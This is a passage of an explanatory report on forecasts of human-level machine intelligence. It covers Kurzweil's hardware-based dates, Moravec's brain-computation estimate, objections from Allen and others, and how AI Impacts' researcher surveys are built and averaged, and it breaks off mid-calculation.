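# Forecasts of human-level machine intelligence and their use in arguments about human uniqueness and death

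## What is forecast, and how a date enters an argument about human beings

Forecasts of human-level machine intelligence are estimates of when, if ever, machines will do what human minds do at least as well as humans. The best known come from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author. In 1999 he predicted that a computer would reach human level by 2029. In 2005 he gave 2045 as the date of what he calls the singularity, when people merge with their machines. He stood by both dates in a 2024 radio interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*.

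Both are technical forecasts, which Kurzweil derives from the falling price of computation. But he and other technological optimists (people who expect machines to match humans within decades and expect great benefit from it) also conclude from such dates that humans will cease to be unique, that a person could survive as a machine, and that people now alive may escape death. These conclusions also require premises about what a human being is and a decision about which event the date refers to.

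### The events that forecasters date

The oldest target still in use is the Turing test, which a machine passes if judges who converse by text cannot reliably tell it from a human. RIA Novosti's profile of Kurzweil, *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026), explains that Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 to measure intelligence by function rather than biology. This rule does not specify how long the conversation lasts, how expert the judges are or how often they must guess wrong, so two people can accept the test and still disagree about whether a given machine has passed it.

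Surveys of AI researchers use stricter targets. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey in which the research group AI Impacts asked about two events. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when, for any occupation, engineers could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, AI Impacts told respondents to ignore any advantage that comes from simply being human, such as eligibility for a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

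Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, their review for the research organisation RAND, that an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom uses HLMI in a weaker sense, for machines that carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The AI Impacts definition sets a much higher bar because it requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In this report, HLMI means the AI Impacts version unless otherwise noted.

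Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the loosest of the terms. It roughly means AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, but nearly every forecaster defines it differently. The definitions Sarma and colleagues list include one in the charter of the company OpenAI (systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level), a stricter one that requires AI to match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, and one that compares AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, such as reasoning and memory. The last gives a score rather than a yes or no, and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 57 percent.

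Kurzweil has given 2029 as the date for several different descriptions of machine intelligence. He told Science Friday that AGI is a computer that can do anything a human can do. In a newspaper interview quoted by ZME Science, he said AGI does everything any human can do "but to a superior level". He distinguished it from human-level intelligence, which he defined as the ability of the most skilled humans in a particular domain. According to TWiT, a podcast network, he requires a machine to match experts in every field at once, which no human has ever done. An observer in 2030 could therefore fairly call the prediction right under one description and wrong under another.

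Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all intellectual domains. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed every human at such activities could design still better machines. The singularity is the hypothetical period that might result, in which machine-driven change goes too fast for unaided humans to follow. Here too Kurzweil's date refers to more than one event, and these events could happen independently. In the radio interview, 2045 is when people will be able to extend their thinking from the brain into computers in the cloud. In BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, it is when humans no longer control AI.

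These targets are far apart. Suppose, for example, that in 2031 a company finishes a system that works through text, speech and software. It drafts contracts, proves theorems, reads medical scans and designs experiments about as well as a good specialist in each field, and in a typed conversation nobody can tell it from a person. It has no body, and no robot on the market can follow its instructions well enough to wire a house or take out an appendix. For some office work, running it costs more than employing a person.

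| Target | Does the imagined system meet it? | What decides the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Yes | Judges cannot tell it from a human by text |
| AGI, as most intellectual work | Yes | It matches specialists across most such work |
| AGI, as most economically valuable work | Unclear | The answer turns on how much of that work is manual |
| HLMI | No | Wiring a house is a task, and some office work costs more by machine |
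| FAOL | No | Electricians and surgeons have occupations |
| Superintelligence | No | It equals good specialists and does not greatly exceed the best |
| Singularity | Not by itself | The singularity is a period of change in the world, which one system may or may not set off |

A forecaster who expects AGI (defined as the ability to do most intellectual work) in 2031 and one who expects FAOL in 2060 could both be right, even though their dates are about thirty years apart. They are forecasting different milestones, so each could accept the other's date without changing their own.

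Forecasters can also seem to disagree when they are only dating different stages. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; it is deployed in widely used products; and it begins to have measurable effects on society. In their example, a researcher predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. The gap between stages can be long. When American factories electrified, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. The gap can also be short, because software spreads over existing networks. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

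The stages are easy to confuse. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, although the survey question told respondents to consider only feasibility. Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents also read the question as requiring deployment. Clarifying definitions does not remove all the disagreement. According to the RAND review, people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, also often reach very different conclusions about timing.

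### What a median year leaves out

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years. Let *T* be the year in which some target is first met. The forecast is a curve *F*(*t*), the probability that *T* falls in or before the year *t*. The median forecast is the year at which the curve reaches 50%.

AI Impacts builds such curves from three pairs of a year and a probability supplied by each respondent. Respondents either name the number of years until the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, or give the chance that the event happens within (usually) 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each respondent's three points and then averages the curves. For HLMI, the average curve of 2023 reached 10% at 2027 and 50% at 2047. In the next round, the 50% year was 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Newspapers tend to print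 only the 50% year.

The median year doesn't show how spread out a forecast is. Two forecasters could share a median of 2047 but differ widely on other years. The first might give 10% by 2030, 35% by 2040 and 90% only by 2100, and the second 10% by 2042 and 90% by 2052. Someone who expects to live until 2040 would have about a one in three chance of seeing the event under the first forecast, and less than one in ten under the second. An argument about people now alive therefore depends on the probability by particular years, which the median gives for only one year.

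A median can also obscure the possibility that the event never happens. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that machines never reach the target, and that if they do, they are as likely to reach it before 2047 as after. The forecaster's median date is 2047 assuming the event happens, but the overall probability that it happens by 2047 is only 30% (half of 60%). AI Impacts uses gamma curves, which all approach 100% over time, so its method assigns no probability to the event never happening.

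Then there are the conditions. The HLMI question asked respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Their answers are thus conditional probabilities, estimates for the worlds in which nothing of that sort gets in the way. To recover a plain forecast one has to put the other worlds back:

*P*(HLMI by 2047) = *P*(HLMI by 2047, given no disruption) × *P*(no disruption) + *P*(HLMI by 2047, given disruption) × *P*(disruption)

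The survey's 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 assumes no major disruption. If, for illustration, the chance of avoiding disruption is 80%, and disruption would lower the chance of HLMI by 2047 to 10%, the overall probability is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 42%. A war or a pandemic would presumably count as a disruption. Whether a treaty that halted AI research would count is less clear, and respondents had to decide for themselves. The survey gave this condition to respondents who answered the HLMI question but not to FAOL respondents, who gave much later dates.

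### Three arguments that start from a date

The arguments concern human identity in two senses. It can mean what sets the human species apart from everything else, or what makes someone the same person from childhood to adulthood, which is usually called personal identity. If explorers found another species as clever as ours, that might call the first kind of identity into question, but everyone would still be the same person as before. Kurzweil's remark, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*, that the singularity will "change who we are" could be about either.

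The argument about uniqueness uses the first sense:

1. By some date, machines will match or exceed human beings in every intellectual ability. (Forecast)
2. What makes human beings unique is only that they alone have these abilities at the human level. (Philosophical)
3. Therefore, from that date on, human beings will no longer be unique.

Origo's *Megvan a dátum* (2026) reports a related view held by the Oxford mathematician Marcus du Sautoy. He thinks people now wrongly believe they are the only beings with a high level of consciousness. He compares what lies ahead to a Copernican journey, at the end of which people will have to recognise that they are neither unique nor at the centre. An argument for his version would replace intellectual ability with consciousness in premise 2. It would then need one more philosophical premise, that machines which match humans intellectually are also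 conscious to a comparable degree.

Personal identity comes in with mind uploading, the hypothetical transfer or copying of a person's mind into a computer by reproducing the working of the brain. According to RIA Novosti, Kurzweil holds that the destruction of the biological brain would not extinguish a person's identity, because a digital brain could copy itself again and again and so last almost indefinitely. Spelled out, the reasoning is something like this:

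1. By some date, engineers will be able to scan a human brain in enough detail to reproduce its working in a computer. (Forecast)
2. The running copy will have a mind, and will not merely behave as if it had one. (Philosophical)
3. A person is a pattern of information or organisation, so whatever continues the pattern continues the person. (Philosophical)
4. Therefore, from that date on, a person can survive the death of the body as a machine.

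Premise 3 is the view known as patternism. It answers a question raised in Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității* about Kurzweil's digital copies, whether something with a person's memories, personality and appearance would be that person or only an imitation. Premise 1 is about brain scanning and neuroscience, which none of the targets in the table covers. A date for AGI is relevant to Premise 1 only when combined with a further forecast that machines as good as human researchers would make uploading feasible soon afterwards.

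The third argument needs the notion of longevity escape velocity, the point at which medical progress adds more than one year of remaining life expectancy per calendar year. Kurzweil explained the arithmetic to Science Friday. Living through a year uses up a year of a person's remaining expectancy, but research currently gives back about four months of it, so the net loss is eight months. He expects the amount given back to reach a full year somewhere between 2029 and 2035, at which point the net loss would be zero. More recently, the headline of Gefen (2026), in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, gave his date as 2032. The argument runs:

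1. By an early date, machines will match the best human researchers. (Forecast)
2. Such machines will speed up medicine enough to reach longevity escape velocity within a few years, and progress will not fall below that pace afterwards. (Forecast)
3. Many people now alive will live until then and will get the treatments. (Forecast)
4. A person whose remaining life expectancy no longer runs down has escaped death in the sense that matters. (Philosophical)
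5. Therefore many people now alive may escape death.

The date matters here because it is compared with a human lifespan, and each year of delay in the first two premises makes premise 3 harder to satisfy. Kurzweil's conduct fits the premise, as TIME notes that he reportedly takes 80 pills a day to improve his chances of living until the treatments arrive. Premise 4 depends partly on what "escape" means. Kurzweil told Science Friday that escape velocity is "not a guarantee", because a twenty-year-old with decades of life expectancy can still die in an accident tomorrow. An optimist can propose uploading a copy as protection against accidents, but the argument then also needs the philosophical premises that the copy has a mind and is the same person.

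## Forecasts from the growth of computing power

Kurzweil and the optimists before him based most of their predicted dates on the price of computer hardware. They treated the brain as a device that performs a certain number of computations per second. They estimated that number, measured how quickly computation had been getting cheaper, and extended the trend to find the year when an affordable machine would compute as fast as a brain.

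Let *B* be the brain's computations per second, *P*₀ the number that a fixed sum (usually $1,000) buys in a starting year *t*₀, and *d* the doubling time, the number of years in which that amount doubles. Hardware then reaches the level of the brain in the year

*t* = *t*₀ + *d* × log₂(*B* / *P*₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. The result is the date when hardware is expected to be powerful enough. To forecast human-level intelligence, the forecaster must also assume that by then, or a stated number of years later, programs will use the hardware about as well as a brain uses its neurons. Most of the disagreement about these forecasts is over this assumption about software.

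### Good and Vinge

I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines. If someone built one, an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and the machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". The argument contains no date, so a reader can accept it and expect the machine in 1990 or in 2300.

Good later gave a date of 1993, give or take ten years, in a 1970 prediction recorded in AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*. He based this on the number of neurons in the brain and on when electronic components would be cheap, fast and well organised enough, though he thought a good understanding of language might serve instead.

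In a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge said he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He too argued largely from hardware trends. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, quotes Vinge's reason for expecting an upheaval afterwards. Vinge argued that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try things out in their heads. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would leave humans behind in a similar way.

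### Moravec's retina

The formula needs a value for *B*, and nobody can read one off a brain. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, got round this by starting with a piece of neural tissue whose job engineers already knew how to program. The retina captures an image, but part of it also processes that image, picking out edges and movement in about a million small regions. Moravec's estimate goes like this:

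1. The retina makes about ten million detections of edges and movement per second.
2. In his experience with robot vision, a computer needs about 100 instructions to make one such detection as well as a human retina does.
3. A computer that replaced this part of the retina would therefore run about 10⁹ instructions per second.
4. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the 0.02 grams of neurons that do this work, so replacing the brain would take roughly 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) instructions per second.

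The last step assumes that a gram of brain does about as much useful computation as a gram of retina. The estimate is too low if the tissue used for language or planning does far more per gram, and too high if much of the brain is redundant.

Moravec was already forecasting when human-level hardware would arrive before he settled on this figure. In 1978 he projected that it would be cheap in ten years, and that thinking machines would begin to appear then if software development kept pace. In *Mind Children* (1988) he put the brain at about 10 trillion operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to reach that level by about 2030. In a 1998 paper, *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, he used the higher figure of 100 trillion but expected cheap machines to reach it earlier, in the 2020s.

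The estimate of the brain's computing power had risen tenfold, but the forecast date was no later because computer power seemed to be growing faster. Moravec reported that the power available to individual AI programs had doubled every year since 1990, reaching 500 million instructions per second by 1998. Reaching 100 trillion would take a little under 18 more doublings, which would end around 2016 at one doubling a year, or around 2024 at one every eighteen months.

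Kurzweil checked Moravec's figure against estimates from two other parts of the brain. Scaling up a simulation of the regions that locate sounds gave about 10¹⁴ computations per second for the whole brain, and scaling up a simulation of part of the cerebellum, which helps control movement, gave about 10¹⁵. He then adopted 10¹⁶ to be safe. The agreement is some evidence that the estimates are about right, but probably weaker evidence than it looks, because all three scale up from regions for sight, hearing and movement. Engineers could simulate these regions partly because they are among the easier ones to understand.

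### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil also offered a theory of why computation should keep getting cheaper. Under his law of accelerating returns, information technologies improve exponentially because engineers use each generation of tools to design the next. In 2005 he put the doubling time at about a year. He also claimed that as a technology becomes more cost-effective, it attracts more money, which raises the rate of growth itself and shortens the doubling time.

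Ray Kurzweil thinks most forecasters go wrong by assuming that the current pace will stay constant. In 1990, for example, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and many of them doubted that they could finish in the planned fifteen years. The job would have taken 10,000 years at a constant pace, but it takes fourteen years if output doubles every year.

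One objection is that exponential growth stops. The physicist Theodore Modis, whose list of historical milestones Kurzweil uses as evidence of acceleration, argues that real growth follows an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens. Kurzweil agrees that this is true of any single technology, but points out that computing has already passed through electromechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, with each taking over as the one before it approached its limits. He also argues that computing is still far from its physical limits, since a one-kilogram computer could in principle perform at least 10⁴² computations per second.

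That answers the claim that growth must stop soon, without establishing how fast it will continue. Four successful transitions from one computing technology to the next make a fifth more likely, but they don't rule out a delay. A ten-year delay would matter a good deal to an argument about people now alive.

### How Kurzweil reached 2045

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation behind the date. With the multiplications filled in from the book, it runs:

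1. One human brain performs about 10¹⁶ computations per second. Ten billion people together perform about 10²⁶.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second.
3. By then the world will spend about $1 trillion a year on computation, up from about $100 billion when Kurzweil was writing. That is enough to buy a $1,000 machine a billion times over.
4. So in the early 2030s the hardware produced in a single year will perform about 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ computations per second, as many as all human brains.
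5. This is not yet the singularity, because it does not expand human intelligence profoundly enough.
6. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ computations per second. A year's production will come to about 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.
7. An expansion of that size would transform human capability, so the singularity falls in 2045.

The argument's main weakness is the move from step 5 to step 7. AI Impacts finds it unclear why a billionfold excess should mark the event when parity in the early 2030s does not. The billionfold figure might give an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should already have happened, but it looks arbitrary as an estimate of when the event will happen. A smaller problem is that Kurzweil compares one year's production of hardware with the total stock of brains, although AI Impacts thinks this makes little difference if machines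 last only a few years. Another is that machines can have some advantages over brains, such as accuracy, without being better overall.

The date also depends on Kurzweil's claim that the doubling time itself shrinks. Between steps 2 and 6, the computing power that $1,000 buys rises a billionfold in about thirteen years, which is 30 doublings, or one every five months. Kurzweil says special-purpose chips and idle computers on the internet might already raise the early-2030s figure to 10²⁰, which would leave 20 doublings, or one every eight months. Both rates are much faster than the yearly doubling he reported in 2005.

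### Why 2029 needs other premises

The forecast for 2029 is for one machine to pass the Turing test, which requires much less hardware. Kurzweil expected supercomputers to have enough power to emulate human intelligence by about 2010, and devices the size of a personal computer to have it by about 2020. On this schedule, the hardware is ready years before 2029, and the date depends on the software.

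He based his forecast for the software on neuroscience. In 2005 he wrote that researchers had good models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year. He expected a detailed understanding of every region within two decades and effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, which left a few years to build a machine that passes the test.

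None of this appears in the calculation of 2045, which counts only hardware. In principle, the world could build hardware capable of another 10³⁵ computations per second every year without anyone knowing how to make the machines think. The 2029 forecast could also be wrong even if every hardware projection came true, because brain science might progress more slowly than Kurzweil hoped. According to AI Impacts, he argues that software will develop fast in some sense, but he never measures its progress in years or compares it with progress in hardware.

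The hardware trend doesn't show how long software will take, and others who extrapolated it made very different allowances for software. Moravec's 1978 forecast allowed no delay. Kurzweil allowed about a decade after $1,000 machines matched the computing power of a brain. In the AI Impacts list, the computer scientist David Waltz predicted in 1988 that hardware would reach human level in 2017 and that human-level AI might take another twenty years. Richard Sutton, another computer scientist, gave a 50% chance in 2015 that software would follow within ten years of sufficient hardware.

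### What the 2024 book keeps and changes

Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) keeps his forecasts of human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045, along with his law of accelerating returns. Some of the basis for the dates has changed, however. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* calls the book more a progress report than a sequel.

Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 has changed. In 2005 he predicted that the new hardware of that year would outdo all human brains a billion times over. In 2024 he predicted that by then people would have connected their brains to computers in the cloud and extended their minds "many millions-fold". A million brains' worth of computation is 10²² computations per second, which is 10,000 times less than the 10²⁶ that the older calculation assumed $1,000 would buy. Kurzweil also explains that his 2029 forecast is for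 a demanding version of the Turing test, under rules he agreed with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor for a bet.

Kurzweil's estimate of the doubling time has also changed, from about a year to about sixteen months. The new estimate fits his figure that a dollar, after inflation, buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, which is between 13 and 14 doublings in some eighteen years. He also reports a 2.8 billionfold improvement between 1969 and 2016, or one doubling every eighteen months. By these figures, the doubling time has shortened only slightly in half a century. The two books may not measure the same thing, since the earlier estimate covered many information technologies. But if sixteen months is correct and does not change, the 30 doublings behind the 2045 calculation take forty years and end in the early 2070s. The shorter run of 20 doublings ends in the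 late 2050s.

He could answer that the new description of the singularity needs less hardware, or that growth will speed up once machines design chips. Either could be true, but the second is itself a forecast about AI, so a forecaster who relies on it is no longer extrapolating the date from a trend.

### If the estimate of the brain is wrong

Critics often begin by pointing out that estimates of the brain's computation could easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000. Such an error would change the forecast date less than one might expect, because a factor of 1,000 is only about ten doublings. The date would move by about ten years if price-performance (the computation a dollar buys) doubles every year, and by about twenty if it doubles every two years.

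The effect of this on forecast dates can be calculated by assuming a constant doubling time from 2005, when, by Kurzweil's account, a personal computer performed about 10⁹ computations per second.

| Doubling time | Year of 10¹⁶ for the price of a PC | Year of 10¹⁹ | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2028 | 2038 | 10 years |
| 16 months | 2036 | 2049 | 13 years |
| 2 years | 2051 | 2071 | 20 years |

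Kurzweil claims that underestimating the required computing power by a factor of 1,000 would delay the singularity by only about eight years, a factor of a million by fifteen, and a factor of a billion by twenty-one. Each further factor of 1,000 adds less delay because he assumes that the doubling time of computing power keeps shrinking.

The forecast is much more sensitive to the doubling time than to the estimate of the brain's computing power. If that estimate is 10¹⁶, lengthening the doubling time from one year to two moves the date by 23 years. A thousandfold error in the estimate moves it by less than that in every row of the table. The choice of $1,000 as the hardware budget also matters. An organisation willing to spend a billion dollars on a single system can buy a million times as much hardware, which puts it 20 doublings ahead. If each doubling takes sixteen months, the first machine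 with the power of a brain may appear about 27 years before an ordinary household can afford one.

The upper figure of 10¹⁹ is Kurzweil's estimate of what it would take to simulate the brain's neurons and connections in detail. He thinks 10¹⁶ is enough for a machine with general human abilities, but copying a particular person's knowledge, skills and personality may require the more detailed simulation. By his numbers, the hardware for uploading someone would arrive ten doublings after the hardware for human-level AI.

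### Allen's objection and the replies

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, attacked the software premise in a 2011 article for *MIT Technology Review*, written with the computer scientist Mark Greaves. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out the argument. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people must understand the brain in scientific detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Science would have to speed up massively to reach a detailed understanding by 2045, because researchers have barely begun to understand the brain. Allen also thought that AI research was progressing more slowly than Kurzweil supposed, which counts against building a mind from scratch.

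Allen and Greaves thought that what they called the complexity brake would keep brain science from accelerating. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) reprints a passage in which they write that understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more", since closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons. If each discovery makes the next one harder, exponential growth in tools and data may produce only steady growth in understanding. The neuroscientist David Linden similarly complained that Kurzweil confuses collecting biological data with gaining biological insight. The genome example is open to the same complaint, because sequencing was a task of known size that faster machines could finish, while nobody knows how much work it will take to understand a brain.

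Kurzweil had already answered in 2005 that the brain's design is simpler than it looks. He thinks much of the fine detail is random and some structures repeat a single pattern. The cerebellum, for example, repeats a basic wiring pattern billions of times. A model of a whole region can also be simpler than a model of one of its neurons, just as an engineer can describe a circuit that multiplies two numbers without describing the physics of its transistors. In his 2011 reply to Allen, he added that the genome, which holds the brain's design, is far too small to specify every circuit separately.

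The genetic argument seems to show that not every circuit in the brain has its own design, but it is a weaker reason to expect quick progress. A short set of instructions can be very hard to work out from what it produces, and the genome produces a brain only through years of growth and learning, which researchers would also have to understand.

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, says that understanding the brain is unnecessary. Scanning already lets people model and simulate systems they don't understand, and he argues that the same could be true of the brain. This is the duplication route on Allen's list. It probably can't avoid neuroscience altogether, because whoever builds the scanner has to know which details to record and which to ignore.

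### What trained networks do to each side

Since 2020, AI has advanced mostly through trained neural networks. Engineers typically start such a network with random connection strengths, give it very many examples, and have a program adjust the strengths bit by bit until the outputs are good. The networks are loosely inspired by the brain, but nobody made them by scanning one. Their makers can't explain in detail how they work.

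Allen and Greaves held that human-level software requires a prior scientific understanding of human cognition. Trained networks write, program and hold conversations, although no such understanding came first. This weakens Allen's argument as a case against human-level AI. Allen did list creating something from scratch as one approach, but he expected little from it by 2045, and it has gone much further than he thought likely.

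The same history gives Kurzweil some support. He recalls that in 1964 Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early network with a single layer of artificial neurons, told him that adding layers should overcome its limits. Rosenblatt died in 1971 without having tested this. On Kurzweil's account, the approach languished until the mid-2010s, when hardware became cheap enough for large networks and large sets of training examples. If that is right, cheaper hardware made a known method of producing intelligent software practical, in addition to running such software once it existed. That is a better reason to take hardware trends seriously than any he gave in 2005, though better algorithms and the mass of text and images on the internet also contributed.

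Kurzweil's argument for 2029 still fails, because it assumed that the software would come from models of the brain's regions, complete by the mid-2020s, and the software came from somewhere else. A machine might still pass his test on time, but that would be little evidence that his forecasts for brain science are sound, and uploading depends on those. The complexity brake is as plausible for brain science as it was in 2011. A person could reasonably think that Kurzweil was roughly right about machines and Allen was right about brains, and so expect human-level AI fairly soon and mind uploading much later, if at all.

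Trained networks also make *B* less useful to a forecaster. Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computation needed to run a mind, but a company must first train a network, which can occupy many chips for months. The amount of training an ability requires has no simple relation to how fast a brain computes. Forecasters can still extrapolate the price of computation, but to predict what abilities it will make possible, they have to look at how the abilities of existing systems have grown as companies have spent more on training.

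## What surveys of AI researchers and panels of forecasters have found

Survey respondents name a date without saying how they arrived at it, so readers can't check their reasoning premise by premise, as they can with a hardware forecast. But researchers know things about software, robotics and the pace of their own work that a hardware trend leaves out.

In one of the first surveys, in the early 1970s, the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked several dozen British and American computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Hardly any expected it within ten years, and most chose twenty years, fifty years or longer. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median expert expected human-level AI around 2040–2050, a figure that *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete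 by AI?* (2025) repeats from Bostrom's 2014 book. The experts also expected superintelligence less than thirty years after that. These dates are for Müller and Bostrom's weaker sense of HLMI, so they are less comparable to recent ones than they look.

### Who answers AI Impacts' surveys

AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It writes individually to people who have recently published at leading venues for AI research. In 2022 it used two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three conferences and a journal and wrote to about 20,000 authors, of whom 2,778 (about 15%) took part. In 2024, according to Portfolio, it wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies (10%). It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

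These response rates are low but not unusual. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. A low rate biases the results little if the people who reply think like those who don't. To make that more likely, AI Impacts paid respondents, sent many reminders and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid mainly attracting people worried about AI. It also looked up the backgrounds of many people who had not replied.

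People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average person invited, and those who did reply expected HLMI earlier than others. A representative sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date. Women replied at about two thirds of the average rate, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. These comparisons can't show whether people with similar backgrounds but different opinions about AI replied at different rates.

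The respondents are also experts in AI research, not necessarily in forecasting, as Grace and colleagues point out. AI Impacts itself recommends treating the results as rough estimates.

### How three answers become a curve, and many curves one

AI Impacts decides at random which respondents name years for fixed probabilities and which give probabilities for fixed years, so the two groups should hold much the same opinions. Their median answers about HLMI in 2023, which Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, sets out, were nevertheless quite different:

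| Version of the question | Median answers |
|---|---|
| "In how many years will the chance be 10%, 50%, 90%?" | 5 years, 20 years, 50 years |
| "What is the chance within 10, 20, 40 years?" | 10%, 30%, 50% |

When AI Impacts asked for the year with a 50% chance of HLMI, the typical respondent put it twenty years away. When it instead asked for the probability of HLMI within a given number of years, the typical respondent gave 30% for twenty years and 50% only for forty. AI Impacts fitted curves to the answers and averaged them, which put the 50% point 17 years ahead for the first group and 34 years ahead for the second. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups. Perhaps people take the mention of forty years as a sign that HLMI could reasonably take that long. Whatever the reason, many respondents don't seem to have a settled probability for each year.

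To combine the versions, AI Impacts needs a complete curve for every respondent. It fits gamma curves, which have only two adjustable numbers and so often can't match all three of a respondent's points. Some fits are very poor. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%. However, when he used more flexible curves that pass through all three points, the combined result hardly changed.

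The method of combining the curves matters more. AI Impacts averages the probabilities for each year. Averaging the years instead wouldn't work, because a few respondents gave enormous numbers. The mean answer for when HLMI becomes 90% likely was about 457,000 years away. Probabilities can't exceed 100%, so no single respondent can distort the average probability so badly.

Averaging probabilities has a less obvious consequence, which a toy case with two respondents brings out. Suppose an optimist's median is 2035 and a sceptic's is 2095. The average of these medians is 2065, but the combined curve can reach 50% decades before or after that:

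| | Optimist | Sceptic | Combined curve reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The optimist is more confident | 50% by 2035, 90% by 2039 | 10% by 2039, 50% by 2095 | 2039 |
| The sceptic is more confident | 50% by 2035, 90% by 2091 | 10% by 2091, 50% by 2095 | 2091 |

In the top row, the probabilities for 2039 are 90% and 10%, which average to 50%. In the bottom row, the same calculation gives 50% for 2091. Each respondent's median is the same in both rows, but the combined date moves by 52 years. The combined date falls near the median of the more confident respondent.

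A change in the published date could therefore mean that researchers expect HLMI sooner, or only that the optimists among them have become more confident. To check this for the change between 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues compared the years that individual respondents had given for a 50% chance, before averaging, and found that these had also become significantly earlier.

### How the dates have moved

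AI Impacts published the latest round of its survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. The dates from it below are given as Portfolio reports them.

| Date of asking | Respondents | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
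| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts' first report on the 2022 survey, *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), gave 2059 for HLMI, a figure some later articles still use. The paper by Grace and colleagues gives 2060.

The year by which the researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away at the end of 2024. Eight years of that 27-year difference come from the passage of time and 19 from revised forecasts. Nearly all of the revision came after 2022. The date moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by thirteen years in little more than a year, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT.

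AI Impacts had meanwhile widened its sample from two venues to six, but this probably didn't cause the drop, because researchers from the four new venues gave answers similar to those from the original two.

The same respondents changed their minds much less about particular abilities. AI Impacts asked about 32 tasks in both 2022 and 2023, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. On average, the 50% year for these tasks moved only one year earlier, and for 11 of them it moved later. This is partly because researchers already expected most of the tasks within about ten years, which left little room for a thirteen-year change. The year with a 10% chance of HLMI also moved little, from 2029 to 2027. Researchers seem to have changed their minds mainly about how long the last and hardest steps would take.

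### Why full automation comes so much later

In every round of the AI Impacts survey, researchers have put full automation of labor (FAOL) more than fifty years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), although by the survey's definitions FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do a surgeon's tasks too. FAOL also requires slightly less than HLMI, because some tasks belong to no occupation.

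Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they name several differences between the questions. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume no major disruption to science. The raw answers allow a rough test of how much this could explain. Respondents who received fixed years gave HLMI an average chance of 55% within forty years, and gave FAOL an average chance of 25% within fifty. Suppose the two events are the same, the assumption about disruption accounts for the whole difference, and a disruption would rule out full automation for the entire period. Then

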